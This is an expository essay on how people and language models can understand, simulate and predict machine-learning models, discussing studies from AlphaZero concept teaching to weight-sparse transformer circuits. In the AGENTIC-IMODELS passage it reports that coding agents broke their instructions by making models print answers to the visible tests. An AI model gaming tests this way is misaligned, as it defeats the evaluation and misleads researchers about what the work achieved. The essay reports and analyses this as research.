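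Their example is a gas in a sealed container. A litre of air contains about 25 sextillion molecules, which constantly hit the walls, and these impacts together produce the pressure. Heating the gas makes the molecules move faster on average. They then hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises if the walls cannot move. The University of Calgary's *Pressure and Temperature* gives chemistry students much the same explanation.

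The exact result takes a little more work. A molecule of mass m that bounces at speed v between two walls a distance L apart hits each wall once every 2L/v seconds. Each impact changes its momentum by 2mv, so it pushes on the wall with an average force of

2mv ÷ (2L/v) = mv²/L

Doubling the speed quadruples the force, since the molecule hits twice as hard and twice as often. The absolute temperature of the gas is proportional to the average squared speed of its molecules, so the pressure rises in proportion to the temperature. Heating the container from 20 °C to 80 °C, or from 293 to 353 kelvin, raises the pressure by about 20%. A scientist needs the formula to calculate the 20%, but can tell without it that the pressure will rise.

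The ability to follow a model without calculating is less exact than the one a forward simulation test usually measures, but it covers many inputs at once. The clerk with the loan model's anonymous weights can calculate an exact result, but only for one applicant at a time.

### What this adds to a run

Suppose a scientist runs a model of the gas at two temperatures and finds a higher pressure in the hotter run. The scientist can't tell from these two outputs whether the pressure would also rise in a container that can expand. Someone who thinks of pressure as molecules hitting the walls will suspect that it might not, because the gas could spread out until its molecules hit each part of the wall less often. A good next step would be a run with a movable piston.

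The same picture helps the scientist notice a suspicious result. If the pressure in a rigid, sealed container falls when the gas gets hotter, the program probably has a bug. If the pressure rises much faster than the temperature, the number of molecules may have increased, as happens with dinitrogen tetroxide, whose molecules split in two when heated.

A scientist can also apply the picture to new cases. Pushing in the handle of a bicycle pump leaves the molecules less distance to travel between impacts, so they hit the walls more often and the pressure rises even at the same temperature. Simulation runs at a single volume, however many, would not show how pressure changes with volume.

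A program could discover some of this by running the model at many temperatures and volumes and fitting a formula to the outputs. That works well if each run is quick and somebody has already chosen what to vary. If each run takes weeks on a supercomputer, a good guess about what to try next saves far more time. People who can make such guesses are valuable, although the criterion does not imply that only people could make them.

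An intelligible theory can also be wrong, like one that treats molecules as tiny hard balls. In *Scientific understanding* (2015), de Regt accepts this, and argues that if understanding required truth, scientists might understand nothing in many, or even all, practical cases. He therefore treats understanding as a skill, the ability to use a theory to predict how a system will behave. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* instead treats it as knowledge of what depends on what, which lets people correctly infer what would happen if things were different.

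Under both accounts, we would test understanding with questions much like those in counterfactual simulation. But the accounts seem to disagree about the loan officer's rule of thumb, which is right about most applicants but not all. De Regt could count the officer's skill in using the rule as understanding even though the rule is false. On the other account, the officer understands the model only as far as the rule is right about what the model's output depends on. The choice between accounts matters little for planning the next run, because the run will expose a bad guess, but it matters more when nobody is going to check the guess.

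### Is reliable prediction enough?

Scientists trust many instruments they cannot explain. Humphreys mentions a long-standing debate about whether users must understand how an instrument works inside to know that it shows them something real. An astronomer who knows little about the electronics in a telescope's camera may still trust it because it has given correct results for objects that other instruments could check.

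Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied similar reasoning to computer simulations in 2018 and called their view computational reliabilism. On this view, scientists are justified in believing the results of an opaque simulation if the process that produces them is reliable. They can judge its reliability from tests of the program, the record of earlier simulations and expert knowledge, without following the calculation.

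This lets scientists keep their best predictions. AlphaFold 2, a neural network, predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person, and biologists can compare its predictions with shapes measured in the laboratory, so it would be strange to ignore it until somebody can follow its calculations.

But scientists often run a model because they cannot measure the thing itself, such as the inside of a star. A model's success in other cases is reassuring only if those cases are similar enough to the new one, which is hard to judge without some idea of what the model's output depends on. A reliable simulation can also justify the belief that something happens without explaining why. Computational reliabilism is therefore a better account of trust than of understanding.

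Others think people can understand an opaque simulation by manipulating it. The philosopher Johannes Lenhard treats opacity as a notable feature of simulation models, according to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In his best-known example, a simulation of a nickel tip pulling away from a gold surface, a thin wire of gold atoms formed between them. This surprised the researchers even though they knew the laws they had programmed. Lenhard argues that researchers can learn to control such a model by changing the conditions and watching what happens, and that this control is a kind of understanding.

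Some of Arora and colleagues' participants likewise learned to change a model's output without getting better at predicting it. People can evidently learn something useful by manipulating a model, but they may still lack the ability de Regt and Dieks ask for, which is to say what the next run will show.

Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world with a machine learning model is usually a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing scientists want to understand, rather than the model's complexity. The asthma rule fits her argument, since it was easy to read but the researchers learned little about asthma from it until the doctors explained it. Still, the doctors could only explain the rule because someone had read it.

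### Learning from an imagined run

People can also learn by running something in their heads. *Learning through Simulation*, by Aronowitz and Lombrozo, discusses a puzzle about two cylindrical glasses of the same height, one wide and one thin, filled with water to the same level. If you tip both at the same rate, the wide one spills first. People often get this wrong, but they often get it right if they close their eyes, hold out their hands as if gripping the glasses, and turn them until they think the water would spill.

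It is possible to work this out with geometry instead. If a glass of height H and width W contains water up to a height h, and is at least half full, it spills when

tan(angle) = 2(H − h) ÷ W

A half-full glass that is as wide as it is tall spills when tilted just past 45 degrees, while one of the same height but half the width spills at about 63. People who turn their hands to imagine the tilt can learn the answer without knowing these angles. They don't see the reason for the answer, even though the process takes place in their own heads. Aronowitz and Lombrozo conclude that mental simulation is a separate way of learning, different from both observation and inference.

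In their view, mental simulation becomes more useful with repetition because it can improve the model in a person's head. When golfers imagine a swing, they find out where the ball would land according to their own sense of movement. If the real ball keeps landing to the right of the imagined one, they can correct that sense. Comparing two real swings, or two imagined ones, would not reveal the error.

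A scientist who predicts a model's output before running it can learn from the comparison. The run will almost always be more accurate, but a wrong prediction shows that the scientist's idea of the model needs correcting. Someone who only runs the model has no prediction to compare with the output. This gives people a reason to practise simulating a model even when a computer can run it.

Aronowitz and Lombrozo built their theory around evidence on bodily movement and argued that it extends to science. The extension is plausible but less certain, since a golfer can compare hundreds of swings in a week, while a scientist may have only a few runs to compare. AI agents can also learn this way. Aronowitz and Lombrozo describe Hallucinated Replay, a training method that corrects an agent's predictions from imagined situations as well as real ones. In some settings it succeeds where comparable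 methods struggle.

### Knowing every weight

Researchers can inspect every part of a neural network and run it as often as they like. Yet Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, wrote that neither they nor anyone they knew felt they grasped how large trained networks process information. They could use fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, and they understood those lines. But they could not say how the network, which had millions of weights after training, told a cat from a dog.

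Speed does not explain what they lacked. A computation can be opaque because it is too fast for people to follow in detail or because no explicit algorithm links its inputs to its outputs, according to a review of Humphreys's earlier book *Extending Ourselves* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. But researchers can stop a neural network at any layer and read any number in it, and its algorithm is completely explicit.

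Lillicrap and Kording think the missing element is compactness. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, yet a player who follows three rules can never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. They estimate that there are about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable games of Go, so a rule that excluded half of them would hardly help. A Go player who has learned a few good rules still has a great deal left to learn.

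They expect the same of any network that handles the everyday world, because so much of the world consists of unrelated details. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. No one could deduce all this from a general principle. A network that uses such facts has to store them, so a short description of the network would have to leave many of them out.

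This is also why they doubt that a theory like that of gases could explain the brain, which they compare to a trained network. Physicists can describe an enormous number of gas atoms with a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, because the atoms are interchangeable and past events affect them only briefly. Brain cells may each be different, and past events may affect them for a lifetime.

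Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying how a network learns. Its architecture, its training objective and the rule for changing its weights can be written in a few equations, and someone who understands them can design a new network for another task. With only the trained weights and no knowledge of how training works, that person could do little except run the network on its original task.

This is a good reason to study training, but lenders and doctors have different questions. Even if they know how training adjusted the weights, they don't know how the network will treat the next applicant or patient. One behaviour of a network may also have a short description even if the whole network does not. Gross and colleagues' account of how their small transformers find the largest number is an example, though that task is far simpler than recognising balloons. Lillicrap and Kording themselves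 allow that people may eventually understand large image networks.

### Teaching grandmasters with a chess program

People may be able to learn parts of a network's knowledge from examples, even when that knowledge is too large to describe. In *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, Stuart suggests that scientists can gain understanding from AI when they use it to increase their own skills. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in chess with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became better than any human player by playing against itself, without studying human games.

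The researchers looked for concepts in the numbers inside AlphaZero's network. Before each move, the program explores many possible continuations. For each concept, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones, and searched for a list of weights v, with as many zeros as possible, that satisfied

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(worse)

at every step. Here z is the list of numbers in one layer of the network for a given position, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A concept in this sense is something that increases along the preferred continuation compared with the others. The researchers also looked for concepts that the preferred continuation avoids.

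The researchers tried to teach each of the candidate concepts to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet know it, and this eliminated 97.6% of them. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not represent those concepts consistently better than human games did.

In the experiment, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to find the best continuation in four chess positions for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those positions, and finally tried to solve new positions involving the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

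| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

(For the last grandmaster, the published table has 7 of 15, but the gain of 6 percentage points it reports fits 7 of 16.)

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it further, to attack a knight, and brought it back to the central square after Black advanced a pawn to drive it away. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king, which makes up for the time the detour seems to waste. Because the pawn has moved, White can later give up the queen and still come out ahead. The grandmasters described some of the program's ideas as new or "not natural".

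All four improved, and their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because any set of whole-number changes that fits their counts gives at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts. With a standard error near that minimum, the gain would still be statistically significant, but the 95% interval would run from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles.

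What the grandmasters learned is also unclear. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have started looking for stranger moves, and that the new puzzles may have differed in difficulty. When they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they found that training on examples of a concept worked better than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They made no such comparison with people. If another group of grandmasters had studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and improved just as much, the concepts would not explain the gain.

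If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they gained a skill they could use in new positions without doing AlphaZero's calculations. Such a skill fits de Regt's view of understanding, but nobody can state it as a theory. Even the researchers found the concepts hard to put into words, and described one only roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board.

The experiment used only concepts that had survived the filters, so it doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network, which plays at grandmaster level, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50% to 65% in its deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain ideas that no player has thought of, or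 they may drop information that isn't needed for the last steps of choosing a move.

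## Can a language model stand in for the person?

Schut and colleagues screened AlphaZero's concepts on an earlier version of the program before showing any to four grandmasters. Ordinary participants are easier to find than grandmasters but still expensive. Hase and Bansal's 32 students made too few predictions to rank five explanation methods. A program can make thousands of predictions in minutes, so researchers have begun giving simulation tests to programs instead of people.

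Some researchers want an easy way to estimate how well people would do, so that they know which explanations are worth testing on people. Others expect programs to read the explanations in practice and want explanations that suit programs. A program that succeeds where people fail gives a bad estimate of how people would do, but it could still be a good reader if no person needs to understand the explanation.

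### Training a program on what people would see

Valerie Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, proposed an early way to make the estimate, called SimEvals. It has three steps:

1. Collect the cases that participants would see, with an explanation of each and the right answer to the question participants would face.
2. Train a small machine learning model on some of these cases to give the right answer.
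3. Test it on the rest.

High accuracy shows that the explanations contain information that helps answer the question. If the program learns nothing from one kind of explanation, researchers can leave that kind out of their study with people.

The table compares programs with people on two tasks. The first was to say whether raising one feature of an input would raise the model's output. The second was to say whether the model's training data contained a particular error, which the researchers created by changing the age of one in ten high earners to the average of 38. The SHAP method gives each feature of an input a positive or negative share of the output. Twenty people tried each kind of explanation.

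| Task | Explanation | Program correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of raising a feature | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | Contributions in an additive model | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Error in the training data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | Contributions in an additive model | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None (model's outputs only) | 67.3% | 40.7% |

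The programs correctly identified which explanations would help people. They also showed that the best method depends on the task, since LIME was the most useful for one task and nearly useless for the other. But people did far worse than the programs, even on the first task, where the program had learned from 16 examples and people from 15. Valerie Chen and colleagues warn against using a program's accuracy to predict how well people will do.

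People who saw SHAP explanations in the first task were right only 41% of the time (with a margin of error of about six points), so they may have done worse than guessing. A positive SHAP share does not mean that raising the feature would raise the output, but people could easily think it does. A program can learn from its training examples to ignore a misleading number. Misreading is only a possible explanation for the low score, because the difference from people without explanations was not statistically significant.

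The researchers also compared programs with Hase and Bansal's participants on predicting a model's output from income data. LIME ranked first for both, but the program had an advantage because, unlike people in the forward test, it was given an explanation of every case it had to predict. LIME's weights add up to an approximation of the output, and with enough training examples the program predicted correctly 100% of the time.

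### Asking a language model instead

SimEvals needs a new program for each kind of explanation. A language model can read the same instructions and explanations that a participant reads, without further training.

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and test descriptions of what seemed to make single units inside GPT-2, an older language model, respond. GPT-4 guessed from each description alone how strongly the unit would respond to each word in other texts. A description scored well if the guesses rose and fell with the real responses, but most scored poorly. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers now tend to describe combinations of units instead. According to *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), they still commonly have a language model write the descriptions.

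A good description of one part of a network may still not help anyone predict the network's output. ConSim tests whether concept-based explanations help with this prediction. These explanations describe patterns in a network's internal numbers and how much each pattern contributes to the output. For example, one concept in a network that sorts biographies by profession might come with the words "dentistry" and "teeth". The simulator first reads a description of the task and sometimes an overview of the network's main concepts. It then studies examples of the network's outputs, with or without explanations. Finally, it predicts the outputs for new texts without any explanations.

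Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 versions of this experiment with GPT-4o mini as the simulator, for about $7. They varied the network, the texts, the explanation method and the amount of information in the prompt, and found that language models ranked the explanation methods consistently. They recommend this approach as an approximation that can help justify the cost of a study with people, and don't claim that it replaces one.

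### When the simulator can do the task itself

Consistent rankings could still be wrong if every simulator took the same shortcut. In September 2026, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, whose first author also led the ConSim study, reported evidence of such a shortcut. The researchers broadly reproduced ConSim's ranking with new networks. They then extended the test to highlighted words and written reasons, and used four language models as simulators.

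Half of the test cases were texts that the network had misclassified, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 0.5. Yet simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets when they saw only the task description and the class names. They had no explanations and had never seen any of the network's outputs. Even a simulator that matched the network on every text it classified correctly would also have to match it on 40% of its errors to score 0.7:

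0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

A simulator could do this without knowing anything about the particular network if both misread the same texts, for example by taking a sarcastic film review literally. Some of the labels treated as correct may also be wrong, in which case the network and the simulator might agree on a better answer.

The researchers suspect that simulators mostly classify the text themselves and give that label as their prediction. Explanations slightly raised the scores of three of the four simulators but lowered the score of the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. Simulators often made the same predictions whatever information they had. On one set of film reviews, they gave the true label nearly 100% of the time with every kind of prompt, which produces a score of about 0.5 on a balanced test.

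Even a misleading concept did not visibly lower a method's score. One method used words such as "scholarship" and "professor" to describe a concept that counted against "dentist" when a network distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons. Another used "dentistry" and "teeth" to describe a concept that counted in favour of "dentist". The second description seems much more useful, but both methods had the same average score of 0.712.

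Explanations helped most when the simulator found the task hard, such as distinguishing anger from annoyance in short comments. Telling the simulator to imitate the network generally lowered its score. These results fit the suspected shortcut, but the researchers acknowledge that they do not prove the simulators ignored the explanations.

ConSim addresses part of this problem. In some versions, it replaces the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so a simulator can't answer "surgeon" just because a biography mentions surgery. It first has to work out from the examples and explanations what Class_0 means.

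To test this safeguard, the replication added a sham method whose only concept for each class was the name of the class. If the network's output is "surgeon", the sham method explains it with the concept "surgeon", which gives no information about how the network works. But when the class names were hidden, the sham method revealed that Class_0 meant surgeons, so the simulator could again classify the biographies itself. The sham method scored higher than every real concept method with every kind of prompt that hid the class names.

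A real method can benefit in the same way even if class names are removed from its explanations, because the word "teeth" identifies the dentists almost as clearly as their name does. A high score may therefore show that an explanation revealed what the labels meant, without showing that it revealed anything about the network.

The paper recommends that researchers who use language models as simulators should:

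- include more of the cases that the network gets wrong;
- include a sham method that leaks the labels, to see whether real methods can beat it;
- use several simulators, preferably capable ones, and report the results for each;
- repeat the test often enough for stable results, and report the size of each effect and its statistical significance;
- choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't easily solve from what it already knows.

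Its own simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so the results may not hold for the best current models. A stronger model might make better use of an explanation, but it would also be better at doing the task itself.

### Predictions from a model's own explanations

Comparing a simulator's predictions with and without an explanation corrects for much of what it could have guessed anyway. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* does this for 18 language models released in 2025. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about realistic cases, such as whether an employee with a given age, job and salary would soon leave the company, and explained its answer. Five language models, four of which were also among the 18, then predicted that model's answer about a similar case. Most of the similar cases came from real records, which avoids impossible combinations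 of facts, and differed from the original in at most two facts.

The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations achieved:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For the largest Qwen 3 model, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%. This was an improvement of 10.3 points before rounding, out of a possible 28.8, so the normalised gain was 36%. A gain of 100% would mean that explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative gain would mean that they made the predictions less accurate overall.

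The table shows the normalised gain for each model, from the smallest in its family to the largest. The last two columns come from a separate comparison of the strongest models in each family. In that comparison, the predictors read either the model's own explanation or one by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Family | Gain for each model | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
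|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 11%, 16%, 24%, 29%, 34%, 36% | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 18%, 37%, 34%, 35% | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 33%, 34%, 35% | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 27%, 34%, 28% | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 31%, 28% | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Every model's explanations helped, though the smallest models' helped least. Beyond a modest size, larger models did not consistently explain themselves better. Models also explained their own answers better than other models did, by about two to four percentage points. The researchers attribute this advantage to self-knowledge, meaning information a model has about its own decisions that an outsider with only the question and answer lacks. Even the Gemma models, which do not write out their reasoning before answering, had this advantage.

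The self-knowledge advantage is statistically clear but small. Another model's explanation gave predictors about nine-tenths of the same gain, so most of the help came from having a sensible reason for one decision when predicting the next, and an outsider who knew the question and the answer could supply that reason.

Part of the gain also came from correcting a weakness in the predictors. When a model gave the same answer to both questions, predictors without explanations wrongly expected a different answer 17% to 39% of the time. With explanations, this fell to 12% to 20%. The strongest predictor made the fewest such mistakes and gained only 4.8 points from explanations, compared with 11.9 for the weakest. People may have different weaknesses, so they might not gain as much from explanations. In Hong and Roth's study with people, the normalised gain was only 5%, although the questions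 and the model were different.

Explanations can also mislead. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car drive on and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve. A person who believed the explanation would also have wrongly predicted that GPT-5.2 would let the car drive on. The average normalised gain was only 6% for moral dilemmas of this kind, compared with 43% for questions about diabetes.

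Hong and Roth's second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared kinds of explanation in June 2026. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, or said the passage didn't contain the answer. GPT-5 mini then predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the small model's answer.

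| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Influential sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Reason given after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential text, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

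Reworded explanations were more fluent but much less useful than quotes of the influential sentence. Single words did not help, perhaps because they mean little without context.

Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but only part of its benefit came from showing how the particular model works. Llama's reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions about the other two models by 18.2 points on average, about three-quarters of its effect on predictions about Llama itself. In one example, the follow-up question was when a certain office was founded, and the reasoning nearly gave away the answer because it already included the fact that the passage didn't mention that office.

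As a check, the researchers trained a smaller language model to imitate each model's answers, with and without that model's explanations as extra training material. Only step-by-step reasoning consistently improved the imitation. The influential sentences did not reliably help, though they had helped GPT-5 mini considerably. An explanation's usefulness can therefore depend on which model is the simulator, and the paper does not establish how closely either simulator matches people.

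### Models made for a machine to read

A mismatch between a language model and people doesn't matter if no person will read the explanation. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *AGENTIC-IMODELS* that AI agents increasingly analyse data themselves, while most interpretable models still produce output for people, such as graphs. They looked for models whose printed description a language model can use.

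They wrote 200 tests, each based on a model trained on invented data. A language model gets only the trained model's printed description and answers a question about that model. It might have to predict an output, name the most important feature, say how changing the input would affect the output, or find an input that gives a certain output. The trained model's agent interpretability score is the share of correct answers.

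One model in their examples prints the equation

y = 2.98 × x₀ + 1.97 × x₁ + 0.03 × x₂ + 0.01

The language model correctly predicted an output of 5.97 when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0. But it failed to find the value of x₀ that gives an output of 8.5, although this takes only a subtraction and a division: (8.5 − 0.01) ÷ 2.98 is about 2.85. The score therefore depends on the reader's skill as well as the description. Most of the tests used GPT-4o, and scores from two newer models correlated strongly with its scores (0.83 and 0.85).

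The researchers had the coding agents Claude Code and Codex search for better models in a loop. In each round, an agent rewrote the program that trains and prints a model, measured its accuracy on 65 datasets and its score on 43 of the tests, and used the results to decide what to try next. The researchers hid the other 157 tests from the agent. Nine runs of this loop produced 467 working models.

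The table compares some of them with existing models. To measure accuracy, the researchers ranked all the models on each dataset and converted each model's average rank to a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Model | Accuracy rank | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.16 | 17% |
| HingeEBM, found by Claude Code | 0.19 | 71% |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline, found by Codex | 0.36 | 80% |
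| Most readable existing models (linear regression and a small tree) | 0.60 to 0.82 | 69% and 66% |

HingeEBM predicted almost as well as TabPFN and was slightly easier for a language model to read than linear regression. Part of its advantage comes from printing a simplified equation. For example, HingeEBM can learn that a higher income raises a loan score only up to a certain point, but its printed equation replaces that bent line with a straight one. The reader then simulates a simplified copy of the model, like a doctor who reads the small decision tree that imitates Wu and colleagues' network. The tests count an answer as correct if it is close enough, but a lender might care a great deal about an applicant for whom the equation and the model give different scores.

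The agents also sometimes cheated by making a model print the answers to the 43 tests the agents could see, although their instructions forbade it. The researchers caught this because these models did much worse on the hidden tests. The sham method in the ConSim replication succeeded in a similar way, by giving the simulator the information it needed without describing how the model works.

Singh and colleagues then gave ten of the new models to four AI agents and tested them on BLADE, a benchmark of 13 datasets, each with a research question and an analysis by human experts. GPT-4o scored the agents' analyses from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness and clarity. The average score rose by 73% for GitHub's Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 47% for Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 32% for Claude Code and 8% for Codex. Pointing the agents to existing collections of interpretable models, rather than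 to the new models, changed their scores by less than 4%.

Although an agent can run a model whenever it needs an exact output, the readable description helped a lot because the research questions were about patterns in the data. One was about the effect of gender on mortgage decisions, and HingeEBM's printed equation showed a small but nonzero effect. The agent could see this in one line, without deciding which inputs to compare. As with the regulator's question about past defaults, the description helped because the agent could learn about many inputs at once.

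The size of the benefit is less certain. The strongest agent gained least, so better agents may need such models less. GPT-4o also both took the tests that guided the search and scored the final analyses. If it prefers short lists of numbered effects, it could have favoured the new models both times. When scoring, it did have the experts' analyses to compare with, but no person checked whether the agents' conclusions had improved. The study also doesn't show whether people would find the new models easier to read.

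### What a machine reader leaves to people

Language models are a weak guide to whether people can use an explanation, because they don't share people's limits. A language model can read a hundred rules and still have all of them available when it answers, so its success doesn't show that the list is short enough for a person. In Hong and Roth's first study, language models' guesses also often differed from people's. A failure can be more informative, because if several capable models learn nothing from an explanation for a task they can't solve another way, people probably won't learn much from it either.

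A language model could also do some of the work that Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted a human reader to do. Its training data includes a lot of medical text, so it might flag as suspect the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, even if nobody had asked about asthma. Researchers would need a new example to test this, because the asthma example is so well known that a language model may recognise it. A language model could also check thousands of models that no doctor has time to read.

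If the language model did object, a person would have far less to understand. A loan officer, for example, could judge a single objection about parents returning to work without reading the whole lending model. But the lender would still have to decide whether the effect on those parents was acceptable, since it had no policy on career breaks for the language model to look up.

It is harder to know when to trust a machine reader that finds nothing wrong. Running the model reveals whether the reader predicted an output incorrectly, but no single run can disprove a report that the model looks fine. Researchers could plant flaws in models and count how many the reader finds, but this would test it only on the kinds of flaw they thought of, and they need the reader to find the others. People also miss flaws when they read models, as they did with the patterns for lung disease and chest pain.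 A person and a machine may at least miss fewer of the same flaws than two language models trained on similar text.

Some people also need to understand a decision themselves. To contest her refusal, CK needed a reason that she could compare with her own records. A language model's ability to simulate Dun & Bradstreet's assessment would not have been enough by itself. Such a model could help her find a reason, but it would have to explain it in terms she could follow. This is also the aim of a recent proposal called agentic interpretability.

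## What can people predict about large neural networks?

An explanation that a person can follow has to be far shorter than a large language model's full computation. A model that uses 10 billion parameters does about 10 billion multiplications to produce each word or part of a word. A person doing one multiplication a second would need about 320 years to do them all.

Nobody will work through a large neural network's computation by hand, but most of the purposes discussed so far don't require it. A safety tester may want to know whether the model would help with a fraud if somebody disguised the request, or whether it would behave differently once it had access to a bank account. The tester has little use for the model's exact next word. People could answer the tester's questions if they knew roughly how the model decides.

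### Operating an algorithm from memory

Barnett's *one way to think about ml transparency* calls a weaker ability of this kind theory simulatability. Barnett contrasts it with decision simulatability, which is close to Lipton's property and means that a person can follow the model's procedure for any input and reach the same output. To test theory simulatability, a person studies the algorithm for a few hours, hands back all the material, and then has to run the algorithm with a pen and a blank sheet of paper. Nobody could pass by memorising large tables of weights, so the person has to work out how the model makes its decisions.

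One of Barnett's examples is Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move in a game by exploring many possible continuations and favouring the moves that turn out well. Someone could learn the method in an hour and then use it to play, although working out a single good move on paper might take years. The same person could not classify even one photograph the way an image classifier does after studying its weights for an hour. Theory simulatability therefore drops Lipton's limit on how long a calculation may take, but requires the person to know the method.

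Barnett objected that Lipton's definition seemed to exclude any model that outperforms people, because anyone who could simulate a superhuman game-playing program could play as well as it does. A commenter replied that training might discover a radically simple model that nobody had thought of, which people could then easily step through. Deep learning doesn't work this way, the commenter added, but other methods sometimes do. For example, Jung and colleagues' bail rule uses only two features, and by their estimates it does better than judges. Decision simulatability limits how much calculation a model can do, but a model that does little calculation can still outperform people, because a rule that is easy to apply can be hard to discover.

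Another objection was that the right idea is compressibility, not simulation. The argument was that a person with enough paper can carry out any program, so the difference between tree search and a table of weights must be that tree search has a short description. Barnett agreed that the two ideas were similar and suggested "practically simulatable" as a clearer name.

A short description is useless if nobody can find it, though. A program of a few lines can turn a short secret number into a million digits that look random. Someone who has only the digits has no practical way to recover the program, and a network's weights could hide a simple method in the same way. The discussion ended with a proposal to use Kt complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. But a quadrillion steps add only about 50 bits, so this measure would count as simple many programs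 that no person could carry out.

Barnett's test also excludes large decision trees, as Barnett accepted when a commenter pointed out that nobody could remember all their questions.

### Predicting a mistake from a mechanism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for short descriptions of what happens inside trained networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare such a description to the equation of a pendulum, which replaces an endless list of positions. They argue that networks that handle new inputs well must contain structure that can be described this way, because such networks have learned some of the regularities in the world. But they don't count every compression as an explanation, since a zip file is shorter than the original file but doesn't obviously help anyone understand it.

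They also distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the network from one whose steps match what the network computes at each layer. The difference matters most for inputs nobody has tried. Tests on ordinary applicants might never expose the two cases the loan officer's rule of thumb gets wrong, but someone who knows the model adds up points can predict its output in both cases without a test.

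In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to train networks whose mechanisms are easier to find. In an ordinary dense transformer, each unit connects to thousands of others and seems to do many jobs. The researchers trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they zeroed all but the largest weights in each matrix, and they kept fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained.

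They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could still do it. They switched off every other unit by fixing it at its average value, so that it carried no information about the input. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers switched off the circuit and kept the rest, the model did much worse on the task.

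One circuit determines which quotation mark closes a piece of quoted text in Python, where the closing mark must match the opening one. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head later in the network uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text. A person could step through all nine connections, or could predict the output without doing any arithmetic.

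Python lists can be nested inside other lists, and another circuit determines whether the model closes one list or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the text so far, and closes two lists if the average is high enough. Knowing this lets people predict how the model might fail, because the average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. Two opening brackets in 20 words give the same average as one in ten. The model should therefore close only one list when a nested list is very long, and stray opening brackets earlier in the text should make it close two when the list is flat.

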